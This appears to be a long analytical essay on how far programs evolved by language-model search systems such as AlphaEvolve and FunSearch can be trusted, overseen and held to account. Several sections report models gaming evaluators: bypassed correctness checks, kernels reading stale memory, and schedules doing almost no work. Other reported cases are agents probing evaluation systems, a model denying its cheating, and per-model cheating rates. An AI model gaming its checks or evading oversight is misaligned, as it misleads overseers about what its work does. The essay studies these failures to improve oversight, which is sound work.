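A rough calculation suggests how much luck to expect. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take about 60 attempts per question to bring the standard deviation of a score down to half a point. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so with three attempts it would be about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then look about 5 points better than it was. (Their estimate is for majority voting on the 2025 exam, so the error in the searches may have been somewhat different.)

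The noise had also distorted the comparison between search methods. At first the baseline seemed to produce the best scaffold of the three. After the ten-attempt retest, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the baseline's, so the two were effectively tied.

Testing every candidate sixty times would cost 20 times as much as testing each one three times, so Gideoni and colleagues recommend testing all of them cheaply and retesting only the most promising. Retesting the top fifth costs about half as much as giving every candidate the longer test. They also advise against choosing by average score alone. A scaffold that scores 12% on nine runs out of ten and 100% on the other has a higher average than one that always scores 20%, but it usually scores lower on any given run. They therefore compared scaffolds by how often a run of one would beat a run of another.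 With both changes, the baseline found a scaffold that did better than the earlier winners and about as well as a majority vote of ten.

Retesting works because the luck that made a program win does not carry over to new runs. If someone gives a single finished program a fresh test, its score won't be inflated, however many candidates it was chosen from. The number of attempts matters only if people rely on the scores used to choose it.

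### Real gains that don't travel

Herrmann and Pallez report that FunSearch evolved the bin-packing program c12 on 20 streams of 120 items each, and c14 on five streams of 5,000. The advantage of c14 held up on a much longer stream, so it can't be mere luck. But Herrmann and Pallez also summarize a benchmarking study by Sim and colleagues (2025), which found that many bin-packing rules evolved with language models, including FunSearch's, generalise poorly beyond narrow groups of problems.

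Testing on fresh streams of the same kind would not have exposed this, nor would counting the attempts. The evaluator correctly measured that the program packed one type of stream well. To avoid assuming that it packs other types equally well, a user has to know which streams the evaluator used. For example, c12 is weak on streams of fewer than 90 items, but the search never penalised it for this because every stream in its evaluator had 120.

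Understanding the program can partly make up for a missing record. Anyone who knows why c12 works can foresee its trouble with short streams. Users of c14 can't foresee such problems from its code, so they depend much more on knowing how FunSearch tested it.

### Discovery and justification in the same test

These failures show why Duede's argument is difficult to apply to evolved programs. In his account of safe use, researchers ultimately justify a result by means distinct from those that produced it. In the knot case, they took an idea from the network and justified it with a proof. In a generate-and-evaluate system, the evaluator's scores guide the search and then often serve as the evidence for its result. This reuse is harmless if the check is conclusive, but if the check is partial, the search has already exploited its errors and the winning score is biased evidence.

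Duede's other example, about earthquakes, is closer to this situation. Researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a main shock. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85. The researchers then compared known physical quantities, one by one, with the network's predictions. Three that geophysicists had not thought relevant explained nearly all the variation in those predictions.

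Duede argues that the revised theory is justified regardless of its origin because it fits physical principles and predicts better than the old one. This is right about the network, since we can judge the theory without knowing whether the network represents the three quantities. But the number of quantities the researchers tried could still matter, because among many candidates a few will match the data well by chance. Better prediction is therefore strong evidence only if it holds for earthquakes that weren't used to choose the quantities.

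The philosopher Charles Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, objects to the distinction between discovery and justification, pointing out that historians and philosophers of science have long doubted that the two separate so cleanly. Scientists decide which ideas to pursue partly by judging how reliable an idea's source is. The developers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had theoretical reasons to expect accurate predictions before anyone had tested it on a large scale, and those reasons helped win it support.

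The objection is true of how science works, but it doesn't apply when a check is conclusive. A mathematician may pursue a conjecture partly because they trust a network, and this doesn't weaken the proof. The objection is stronger when the evidence is statistical. The justification must then include facts about the search, because without them nobody can tell how strongly a score supports the program's correctness.

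### Reliable workflows with unreliable models

Rathkopf proposes assessing the reliability of the whole workflow around a model instead of the model itself. His proposal builds on Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable computational process can justify belief in its results even if nobody can see how it works. Rathkopf applies this view to generative models, which sometimes invent things. He holds that such errors are inevitable, because a model that goes beyond its training data will sometimes be wrong, and that the model's opacity prevents anyone from tracing an error to a faulty part.

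AlphaFold 3 illustrates the proposal. Some stretches of a protein have no stable shape, and the model tends to predict a compact one for them. Extra training reduced this problem but could not eliminate it. So the system generates many candidate structures and ranks them, using predicted error and rules from chemistry, such as a penalty for atoms that overlap. It then attaches a confidence score to each part of the chosen structure. The developers tested these scores on proteins outside the training data and found that low scores identified the regions with no stable shape. Scientists can therefore rely on the high-scoring parts and treat the rest with caution, although the model still predicts structure that isn't there.

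An evolutionary search also places an unreliable proposer inside a process that filters its output. Another of Rathkopf's examples, the weather system SEEDS, shows why the details of the filtering matter. SEEDS takes a few conventional forecasts and generates many more, typically 512 in all. Any one of them might combine temperatures and pressures that could not physically occur together. But because SEEDS pools its outputs, such forecasts barely affect the estimated chance of rain as long as they are fairly rare and don't all err in the same direction. A search that keeps only the top scorer is instead especially likely to pick a candidate with a large error in its favour, so a final retest makes an evolutionary workflow much more reliable.

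Ramón Alvarado challenges computational reliabilism in a 2026 book chapter, which Rathkopf discusses. Alvarado argues that a judgment of reliability strong enough for rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails. People generally can't know this about deep neural networks, because they can't trace errors to particular steps in the computation. Reliabilists must therefore either address the opacity after all or admit that their assessments aren't good enough for rigorous science.

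Rathkopf answers that this assumes the model is the thing to assess. To build a reliable workflow, people need to know the conditions in which errors occur and enough about the subject to catch them or allow for them, but they don't need to know what inside the network caused them. The AlphaFold 3 team knew that errors were likely in shapeless regions and knew from biochemistry what those regions look like. That was enough to design the ranking and the confidence scores.

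This answer works only where such knowledge exists. Rathkopf accepts that it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow around a generative model without a mature science of the subject. A good record on past tests can't replace that science, because someone still has to judge whether future cases will resemble the past ones. In bin packing, people who know which item sizes to expect can foresee when c12 will stop working. But a company that evolves a scheduling program for a system it barely understands has only test scores to go on, so Alvarado's worry fully applies.

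### What people need to know about the search

When a program has a conclusive check, people can judge its correctness from the program, the check, and a clear statement of what the check establishes, without knowing anything about the search. When a program has only partial tests, they should ask how many candidates the system tried, how the scores were spread, how noisy the test was, which cases guided the search, and whether the final score came from new cases. A complete lineage, including the losing candidates, can answer most of these questions.

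Judging a scaffold's correctness may also require knowing what its language model was trained on. A scaffold calls the model every time it runs, so it could score well on an exam whose answers were in the model's training data. Gideoni and colleagues used the 2025 AIME for the final test partly because GPT-4.1 nano's knowledge ends in June 2024. This can be checked by comparing dates, without inspecting the network.

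The model's inner workings could in principle also be evidence of a program's correctness. If researchers found that a model had reproduced a routine from a well-tested library, they would have some reason to trust the routine on untested inputs. But they could learn the same thing by comparing the code with the library, and running more tests would usually be easier than either. Understanding the model's inner workings would help most when the tests cover few cases, the code is hard to follow, and the model may have fitted its program to the tests at the expense of the task.

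## What reading the program shows an overseer and what it misses

Oversight here means finding and stopping unacceptable programs before or during use. A program can be unacceptable even if its answers are right, for example because it copies private data or ties up a machine that other people need.

The argument for overseeing by reading is that a finished program does only what its code and environment allow, whatever the model's reasons for writing it. A bin-packing function from FunSearch, for example, only has to give the skeleton a score for each bin. If it contains no instruction to open a file or contact another computer, the worst it can do is crash, run slowly or waste bins. Ruling out a kind of harm can take much less understanding than predicting a program's choices. An overseer can make this check on c14 as well as c12, even though reading c14 doesn't show where the next item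 will go.

The argument is weaker for an agent scaffold, which calls a language model each time it runs, because reading the code doesn't show what the model will reply. The argument also depends on readers being able to recognise a bad program. This is hard when a program exploits its evaluator, because the program looks like a success.

### High scores for work not done

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in a problem's setup instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes came from a cheap language model in the setup that gave unreliable answers. Others came from evaluators that checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so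 on. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at each of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes despite being negative on half the interval. Anyone who knew the requirement could see the problem in that formula, but it would be much harder to see in a function that a program assembles from thousands of numbers.

The four mathematicians noticed these loopholes in their own experiments, and other users have had the same trouble. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One participant's run produced a new type of list that "updated the meaning of length", which could give the evaluator a false measurement. Another said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Participants mostly judged a run by its score chart, the mathematical objects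 the programs built, and pictures of those objects, and they seldom worked through the code.

The best-known case is from Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search for faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations and released more than 17,000 kernels as "verified". The Twitter user @main_horse then tested some of them and helped establish that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases.

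Sakana already knew that its system could cheat. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company had thrown out some early results because kernels reused output from an earlier run of the standard code. Lange and colleagues also report checking their top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and for code that looked trivial or exploitative. Only the evaluator checked the great majority of the 17,000 kernels.

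Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the set of tasks that Sakana used, lists a similar trick. The kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds a correct answer. A reader can see that the kernel computes nothing, but has to read the evaluator as well to see why it passed.

The most systematic search for exploits is in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). They ran three evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks, then checked whether the winning programs had completed the tasks. On one task, scheduling database transactions, the best program scored five times as high as the best one found without evolution, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

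| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this | How the researchers caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | Rerunning the program and counting |
| Planning a data broadcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Rerunning the program and counting |
| Planning a data broadcast | A falsely low price | 2 of 113 | Comparing the program's network with the real one |
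| Serving a language model | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | Success rates in the log |
| Packing circles | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 | The evaluator checks the output |
| Spreading points in a triangle | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 | The evaluator checks the output |

The evaluator calculated each plan's cost from network data that the program itself supplied, so rerunning the program any number of times would have given the same false price.

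People found most of these exploits by running the programs and checking their output, with little help from the code. Reading works better when the exploit is explicit in the code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in a setting where they could easily cheat, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting the clear cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. A schedule that leaves out 297 transactions could be harder to catch by reading, because the cause might be a loop that looks ordinary but stops too early.

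### A reviewer's misses and a model's defects

How far anyone should trust a program that has passed a review depends partly on how many bad programs went in. Let $p$ now be the share of programs that have a defect before the review, and $d$ the share of defective programs that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer never rejects a good program, then

$$P(\text{defect} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + 1 - p}$$

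| | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of programs are defective | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% of programs are defective | 2.4% | 11% |

In the worst case, 200 of 1,000 programs are defective and the reviewer catches 100 of them. The other 100 pass review with the 800 good ones, so one in nine of the programs that pass is defective. With the better source and the better reviewer, the proportion is about one in 1,000.

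Both $p$ and $d$ depend on which model wrote the program. $p$ is higher if the model often exploits evaluators, and $d$ is lower if it writes tangled code or misleading comments, because the same reviewer will miss more. Evidence about the model therefore matters even if someone reads every program. A track record is enough, and people can collect one without knowing what happens inside the model.

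The defect rate in the formula should be the rate among programs that reach the reviewer, which may be far higher than the rate among all proposals. In the experiments by Oved and colleagues, 3 of 120 runs of 200 proposals each ended with a transaction exploit ranked first. If every proposal had the same independent chance of producing the exploit, and the exploit always won, that chance would be about 1 in 8,000. A search of 1,000 proposals would then end in an exploit about 12% of the time, and a search of 10,000 about 72% of the time. These figures are rough because real proposals build on one another. Still, a longer search gives the model more chances to find a loophole, and the evaluator then promotes the programs that exploit it.

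### How much models differ

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models broke the rules of its own tests. The models had to find a string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within a defined scope. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the evaluation software. The rates varied between models but did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and AISI concludes that training has a large effect on them. So an overseer can't guess a proposer's $p$ from its capability. They can't get it by asking the proposer either, since models did not reliably admit to cheating.

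The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker on 1 December, and its results have a larger spread. The company pays for these tests itself, though it also evaluates models privately for AI labs. The table gives cheating rates over 25 scenarios, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The last column applies the formula above, using each rate as $p$ and assuming the reviewer catches 90% of defects.

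| Model | Cheating rate | Defective after review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 14% |

The scenarios test agents at work, so the rates may not carry over to evolved programs. But the two values of $p$ in the earlier example, 1% and 20%, are well within the range measured for models people now use.

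The low cheating rates are less reassuring in a long evolutionary search, which can give a model thousands of chances to cheat in one run. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that small rates add up because agents have chances to cheat many times a day.

Fewer studies directly compare proposers inside an evolutionary search. Oved and colleagues repeated the transaction task with Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-5 mini and found no exploits among its 118 winning programs, compared with 3 among GPT-5 mini's 120. That difference could easily be due to chance. On the broadcast task, three of Gemini's winning programs misreported their price, compared with two of GPT-5 mini's.

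The proposer can also change without the overseer doing anything. Google's AlphaEvolve service, for instance, has repeatedly changed its default model. Each change could alter both $p$ and $d$ even if a customer's evaluator and review stayed the same.

### More code than anyone can read

An AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. Bäuerle and colleagues say these programs are often thousands of lines long. At an assumed rate of 400 lines an hour, a careful reader would need five hours to read one 2,000-line program and about 50 working years to read 20,000 of them.

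An overseer who cares only about what will be used can read the winning program and skip the rest, but that program may be among the hardest to read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that detect something from a language model's internal activity. An early program in the run made a simple change to a known design, while the one from the end had complicated gating and regularization. On new data, the evolved probes improved on their starting point by less than expected, and some runs exploited the evaluator.

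If the winner turns out to be an exploit, the runner-up may be one too. In the worst of the transaction runs, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a single exploit with an inflated score keeps getting picked as a parent, and its descendants take over the population. The paper's system, Vesper, has a second AI agent read each candidate that passes the evaluator, and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. An agent can read far more code than a person can, but if it is the same model as the proposer, or has learned from similar data, it may tend to miss the mistakes that the proposer tends to make.

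Shared mistakes also change what a low defect rate means. Suppose a company uses 100 evolved programs, each with a 0.1% chance of a hidden defect. If the defects are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one program is bad, and almost no chance that many are. If the programs share any defect, the chance that any are bad is only 0.1%, but then all 100 are. The expected number of bad programs is the same, but in the second case no program can back up another. Using several models may not prevent this. Lange and colleagues drew kernels from four models and found that their strategies were often similar.

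*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) gives a small example of a defect shared by two evolved programs. The programs decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. The evaluator never checked that a program kept the number of items its budget allowed, and the search exploited the missing check. The researchers added the check and then had to make the same repair in both programs.

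One advantage of shared defects is that finding a defect in one program can lead an overseer to the others that have it. This requires a record of lineage that shows which programs share an ancestor or proposer. In another run of the same project, the program from iteration 1,264 turned out to be an exploit. The researchers rejected it and instead reported the program from iteration 1,073, which the search had since dropped.

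### What the source code leaves out

Even a perfect reading of a program's source code leaves its environment unexamined. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, illustrated this in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, using a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. He described how to alter a compiler so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it would add a secret password chosen by the attacker. A reader could spot that alteration in the compiler's source code, so Thompson added a second, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. The attacker could then delete both from the source code. Anyone who read the source of the compiler or the password program would find nothing wrong, but every new version of the compiler would still contain the alterations.

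Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect users from untrusted code, and suggested that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more. For evolved programs, this supports collecting evidence about the proposer. It doesn't show that evolved code is especially dangerous, because most evolved programs run on the same compilers and libraries as other code, and a model that can only submit a Python function can't change them.

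The argument applies more closely when a program can change how its evaluator works. The list with a redefined length is a small version of Thompson's trick. An evaluator that measures a list's length looks correct to anyone who reads it, but the evolved program changes what the measurement returns. The exploit at iteration 1,264 altered code outside the block that the model was meant to change. OpenEvolve marks this block, but its default prompt didn't mention the markers, and the software that applied the model's edits didn't enforce them.

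The computer scientist David A. Wheeler proposed a partial defence against Thompson's attack, which is to rebuild a suspect compiler from its source with the help of a second, independent compiler and check that the result is identical to the original. The equivalent for an evolved program is to run it in a fresh environment, with a test that someone else wrote and that played no part in the search.

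Source code also doesn't show where its numbers came from. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents run their own experiments before submitting a program. In one run, on the same kind of stream as c12, an agent generated 400 practice streams and estimated how much space a bin would end up wasting, given how much room it had left. From this it built a packing rule around 13 numbers, which it tuned on the practice streams. On hidden test streams, the rule reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum from 6.6% to 5.4%. If the agent had somehow obtained the hidden streams and tuned the numbers on those instead, the program could have had exactly the same form, and a reader would still see 13 plausible numbers. The record of what the agent did could show which streams it used.

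An agent can also do things during a search that leave no trace in the program. AISI describes a test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. FunSearch's model could only return text, so it could affect things only through the programs it wrote. Agents with tools can act in other ways, which an overseer can't see by reading the final program.

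### Inspecting the evaluator

The evaluator is in some ways better to inspect than the program or the model. People usually write it, a whole search may depend on one evaluator, and closing a gap in it stops every exploit that relies on that gap. In the table of exploits above, the two evaluators that checked the programs' output let no exploits through in 240 runs. For the point-spreading task, the evaluator rejected any answer with a point outside the triangle. Oved and colleagues note that they could have avoided all their reruns by storing one number per candidate, the share of the job it had completed.

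An inspection should also cover what the evaluator returns to the agent. When a program fails in AgenticEvolve, the agent receives the type and location of the error, and sometimes a short message from the evaluator, but not the program's printed output. If it received that output, a program could pass it a summary of the hidden test data by reading the data, printing the summary and crashing. Peng and colleagues added this restriction after their bin-packing runs, so they audited those runs and found no access to the evaluator or the hidden streams. They acknowledge that the operating system does not enforce the separation.

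But people are bad at foreseeing exploits. In the AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied, an AI agent checks each evaluator for known weaknesses before a run starts. The agent caught many common weaknesses, but new exploits still emerged regularly. In its 2025 statement, Sakana said only that its repairs would eliminate "many" of the loopholes in its evaluator. Its later work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, tests kernels under more varied conditions and adds language models that check them for errors.

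People often discover an evaluator's flaws from the programs that exploit them. The mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study would launch a short exploratory run, look at the results, tighten the evaluator and start again. It makes sense for an overseer with limited time to do the same before starting a long search, and then to run the winning program through an independent test before reading it. How much effort to spend reading it should depend on the proposer's record and on how much harm the program could do.

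Reading the program is still worthwhile because an evaluator checks only what somebody thought to include. Suppose a company evolves a program to schedule its customers' jobs, and the evaluator measures speed and checks that every job finishes. A program that also wrote customers' names to a public log would lose no points for it. A person reading the program would probably object at once, even though nobody had listed privacy as a requirement.

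## Accountability: which records and explanations are owed

Some bad programs will get past every reviewer, and the people they harm will want someone held responsible. The company that deployed the program may have to explain a decision to the people it affected, show that it followed a proper procedure, or compensate them for the harm. These duties are separate, so a company can explain exactly why its program delayed a customer's work and still owe the customer money, or follow every procedure and be unable to explain the delay.

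### A scheduler that starves large jobs

AlphaEvolve's scheduling function for Google's data centres is a good test case because it is short, public and in use. Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns incoming jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs even if it has idle processors, so those processors are stranded. To reduce this waste, Novikov and colleagues evolved a function that ranks the machines with enough room for a job. If the job would take a share $x$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $y$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

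$$-\left(x + y + \frac{x}{y} + \frac{y}{x}\right)$$

Borg prefers machines with high scores, though it also weighs other objectives.

The two fractions add up to 2 when $x = y$ and to more otherwise, so they favour machines where the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate and strand neither. The $x + y$ part favours machines with plenty of room. This is easy to follow, but the published code calls $x$ and $y$ "residuals", which suggests what the job would leave over, when they are the shares it would take. An investigator who trusted the names would conclude that the function ranks nearly full machines higher, when it actually ranks nearly empty ones higher, other things being equal.

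Google tested the function in a simulator on recent workloads not used in the search, then rolled it out to all its data centres. It recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, and by May 2025, according to Novikov and colleagues, it had been in production for over a year. They preferred it to a neural network trained by trial and error, partly because it performed better and partly for its "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". These are an operator's reasons, since engineers who have to fix a scheduler need to know what it does but don't need to know why Gemini wrote it.

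Novikov and colleagues also call the function's decisions "effectively correct by construction", because the function ranks only machines that Borg has already determined can run the job. So it can't put a job on a machine that is too small, but it can still make a job wait.

In a hypothetical incident, customers' largest jobs wait for days. Two machines each have 64 processor cores and 256 GB of memory. One has 16 cores and 64 GB free, and the other is empty. A job that needs 8 cores and 32 GB would take half of what is free on the part-filled machine, for a score of −3, or an eighth of the empty one, for a score of −2.25. The function gives the empty machine the higher score, so the job goes there. If the next job needs a whole machine, it has to wait, although it could have started at once if the small job had gone to the part-filled machine. With a steady supply of small jobs, it might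 never start, which engineers call starvation. Borg's other objectives may well prevent this in practice.

| Evidence | What it would help an investigator settle |
|---|---|
| The deployed code and its settings | Which rule was in force when the jobs waited |
| Logs of waiting jobs, free machines and scores | How the rule applied to these jobs |
| The previous scheduling function | Whether the same jobs would have waited anyway |
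| The evaluator and simulator | Whether waiting time affected a candidate's score |
| The workloads used in the search and in the final test | Whether they included enough large jobs |
| The rejected candidates and their scores | Whether a fairer function would have done nearly as well |
| Approvals, alerts and complaints | Who decided to deploy the function, what they knew, and when they could have withdrawn it |
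| The model's stated reason | What the engineers had read about the function before they approved it |

Engineers would learn the most by running the logged jobs through the simulator twice, once with the evolved function and once with its predecessor. If the large jobs waited only under the evolved function, it probably caused the delay. Engineers could then remove $x + y$ from the formula and run the jobs again to see whether that part was responsible. The lineage could show when $x + y$ entered the program and which other programs inherited it. None of these steps requires knowing what computation inside Gemini produced the formula.

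### What each duty needs

To explain the delay, the company could tell the customer that the job needed a whole machine and that the scheduler had been spreading smaller jobs over the emptiest machines. To give this explanation, the company needs a log of the case and a program whose behavior someone can predict, but the history of the search would add almost nothing. If the scheduler had worked like c14, the company could have given the arithmetic behind each placement, but the customer would have learned little about how to avoid the next delay.

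To show that it followed a proper procedure, the company has to account for both how it ran the scheduler and how it developed it. For how it ran the scheduler, it has to show that it applied the same function to every customer. For development, it has to show that it tested the function on new workloads and that someone with authority approved it, which requires part of the search record, including the evaluator, the workloads and the number of candidates.

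Who bears the cost depends on the contract and on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, the victim has to show a defect and the damage it caused, and the company's reasons don't matter. Under negligence, a court considers what a careful company would have done, so test results and ignored warnings become important.

In a negligence case, the model's stated reason for a proposal can be evidence even if it isn't what led the model to make the proposal. Suppose the model had written beside the formula that large jobs might have to wait, and an engineer had read this and approved the function anyway. The note would show that the engineer knew about the possible delay, and the customer's claim would not depend on whether the note also described what happened inside the model.

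### Why source code alone does not show a fair procedure

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, call a decision process procedurally regular if it applies the same announced rules in every case. They argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show this.

Publishing the code is not sufficient, partly because a reader can't tell whether the company used it. A log of what the program did helps only if nobody could have altered the log. Programs also change, so the published version may be out of date by the time anyone studies it.

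Randomness makes accountability harder. Suppose a lottery program gives every entrant a random number and picks the lowest. The code is simple enough for anyone to check, but an official could rerun it until a friend won, and every result would be consistent with the code. Kroll and colleagues apply this point to the lottery the United States uses to award some visas.

Their remedies show why publication isn't always necessary either. Before making any decisions, an organisation can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the program. The string doesn't reveal the program, but it prevents the organisation from secretly substituting a different program later. A court can then examine the program in private and check that it matches the string. With a zero-knowledge proof, the organisation can show, without revealing the program to anyone, that the committed program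 produced a particular decision. Any random numbers the program uses should come from a source that no interested party controls.

With these tools, a cloud company could prove that it had used the same scheduling function for every customer. But that function might still consistently starve large jobs. Kroll and colleagues concede the general point that applying a rule consistently doesn't make it a good rule.

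The lottery problem also applies to the search. FunSearch kept the best of 140 cap set runs, which is fine because anyone can check the set. But a cloud company whose own jobs are mostly small could run a search for a scheduler 140 times and keep the function that helps small jobs most. The code would look neutral because it would mention only processors and memory. To rule this out, the company could commit in advance to the evaluator, the test workloads, the number of runs and the rule for choosing a winner.

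The company would also have to save the model's replies in a form nobody can alter. Kroll and colleagues want decisions to be reproducible, but an outsider can't reproduce a search that used a private model, especially once the owner has replaced that model. The outsider can still rerun the evaluator on every saved program and check that the company chose the winner by the rule it had committed to.

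### Answering for the method or for the result

Record-keeping duties also affect how engineers work, because engineers know that someone may question them later. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments on process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out.

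Most of the experiments, including those in a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, favour process accountability. People who had to justify their methods were less likely to persist with a failing investment, gave better-calibrated probabilities, and searched for information more thoroughly. This is probably because pressure for results adds stress without helping people see how to succeed.

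Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know which methods their evaluators approved of, so they had to prepare for any question. Employees usually do know, and can protect themselves by following the approved method even when it is bad. The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently. Participants who answered for their methods usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while some of those who answered for results only received a bonus for good results.

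The benefit also depends on the task. According to *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), process accountability consistently improved judgment on simple tasks, but not on complex ones in which clues must be considered together. In a ten-month forecasting tournament on world politics, people held accountable for their accuracy outperformed people held accountable for their reasoning, by a margin that grew over time. Those held accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

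Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that only quite specialised forms of accountability make people think more self-critically. They need to expect questions from an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressed to defend what they have already said or done.

For an evolved scheduler, this suggests questioning the engineers before the search begins, when they can still change the evaluator. An outside reviewer could ask why they chose it and which customers might be worse off under a program that scores well on it. After an incident, the engineers would have to defend their choice. If the review were only a box on a form marked "evaluator reviewed", people would probably tick it without much thought. Someone should also be accountable for how long jobs wait in practice, because that gives them a reason to look for failures that no form lists.

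### Aviation: verify the output or qualify the tool

Certification rules for aircraft software come closest to a choice between understanding a program and understanding what produced it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 20-115D* (2017) describes the main standard, DO-178C, as a set of objectives, activities for meeting them, and evidence that they have been met.

A company that uses software tools to do some of this work may have to qualify them, that is, show that they are dependable enough for the job. *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, an explanatory paper from FAS, a forum of aviation software specialists, says a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output.

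How strict the qualification is depends on what could go wrong. LDRA, which sells testing tools, describes the levels in its *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*. A tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software can introduce an error, so it needs TQL-1, the strictest level, for the most critical software and TQL-4 for the least critical software in the scheme. A tool that can only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5.

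If engineers used AlphaEvolve to write flight software, it would be a tool that can introduce errors. They could avoid qualifying it by verifying the evolved program as thoroughly as the standard requires for code that a person wrote. Why Gemini proposed the program would then be irrelevant to certification. If they skipped any of that verification because they trusted AlphaEvolve, they would have to qualify it.

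That would be very hard. FAS adds that the tools used to build a tool at levels TQL-1 to TQL-4 also need qualification, unless someone verifies their output. For AlphaEvolve, this would seem to include the software that trained Gemini, and nobody can fully verify the network that software produced. In practice, the engineers would have to verify the program. The evaluator might need qualification too, if they used its tests in place of checks that the standard requires.

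Google has taken a similar approach without any such rule. When AlphaEvolve optimised low-level code for part of a language model, it compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. These systems must automatically log events while they run and be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and stop it. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has delayed many of the high-risk duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian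 regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for hiring and credit systems.

The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), leaves the articles on logging, transparency and oversight unchanged. It keeps the requirement for technical documentation, though smaller companies can use a simplified form. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the test results. The reasons are the developer's own, so for an evolved program they would include why the developer chose the evaluator and the search space. The developer can explain those choices without knowing why the model proposed a particular line of code.

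The Act also entitles people to an explanation of some high-risk decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A bank using an evolved credit rule could meet this requirement with a legible program and a log, but would struggle if the program were as tangled as c14.

Customers whose jobs were starved would get less help from the Act. The high-risk category covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but under the amendment a system used only to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An ordinary data-centre scheduler would probably fall outside the category. One that could delay an ambulance service's computers might fall inside. Even then, the right to an explanation doesn't cover infrastructure systems, so the customers would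 have to rely on their contracts.

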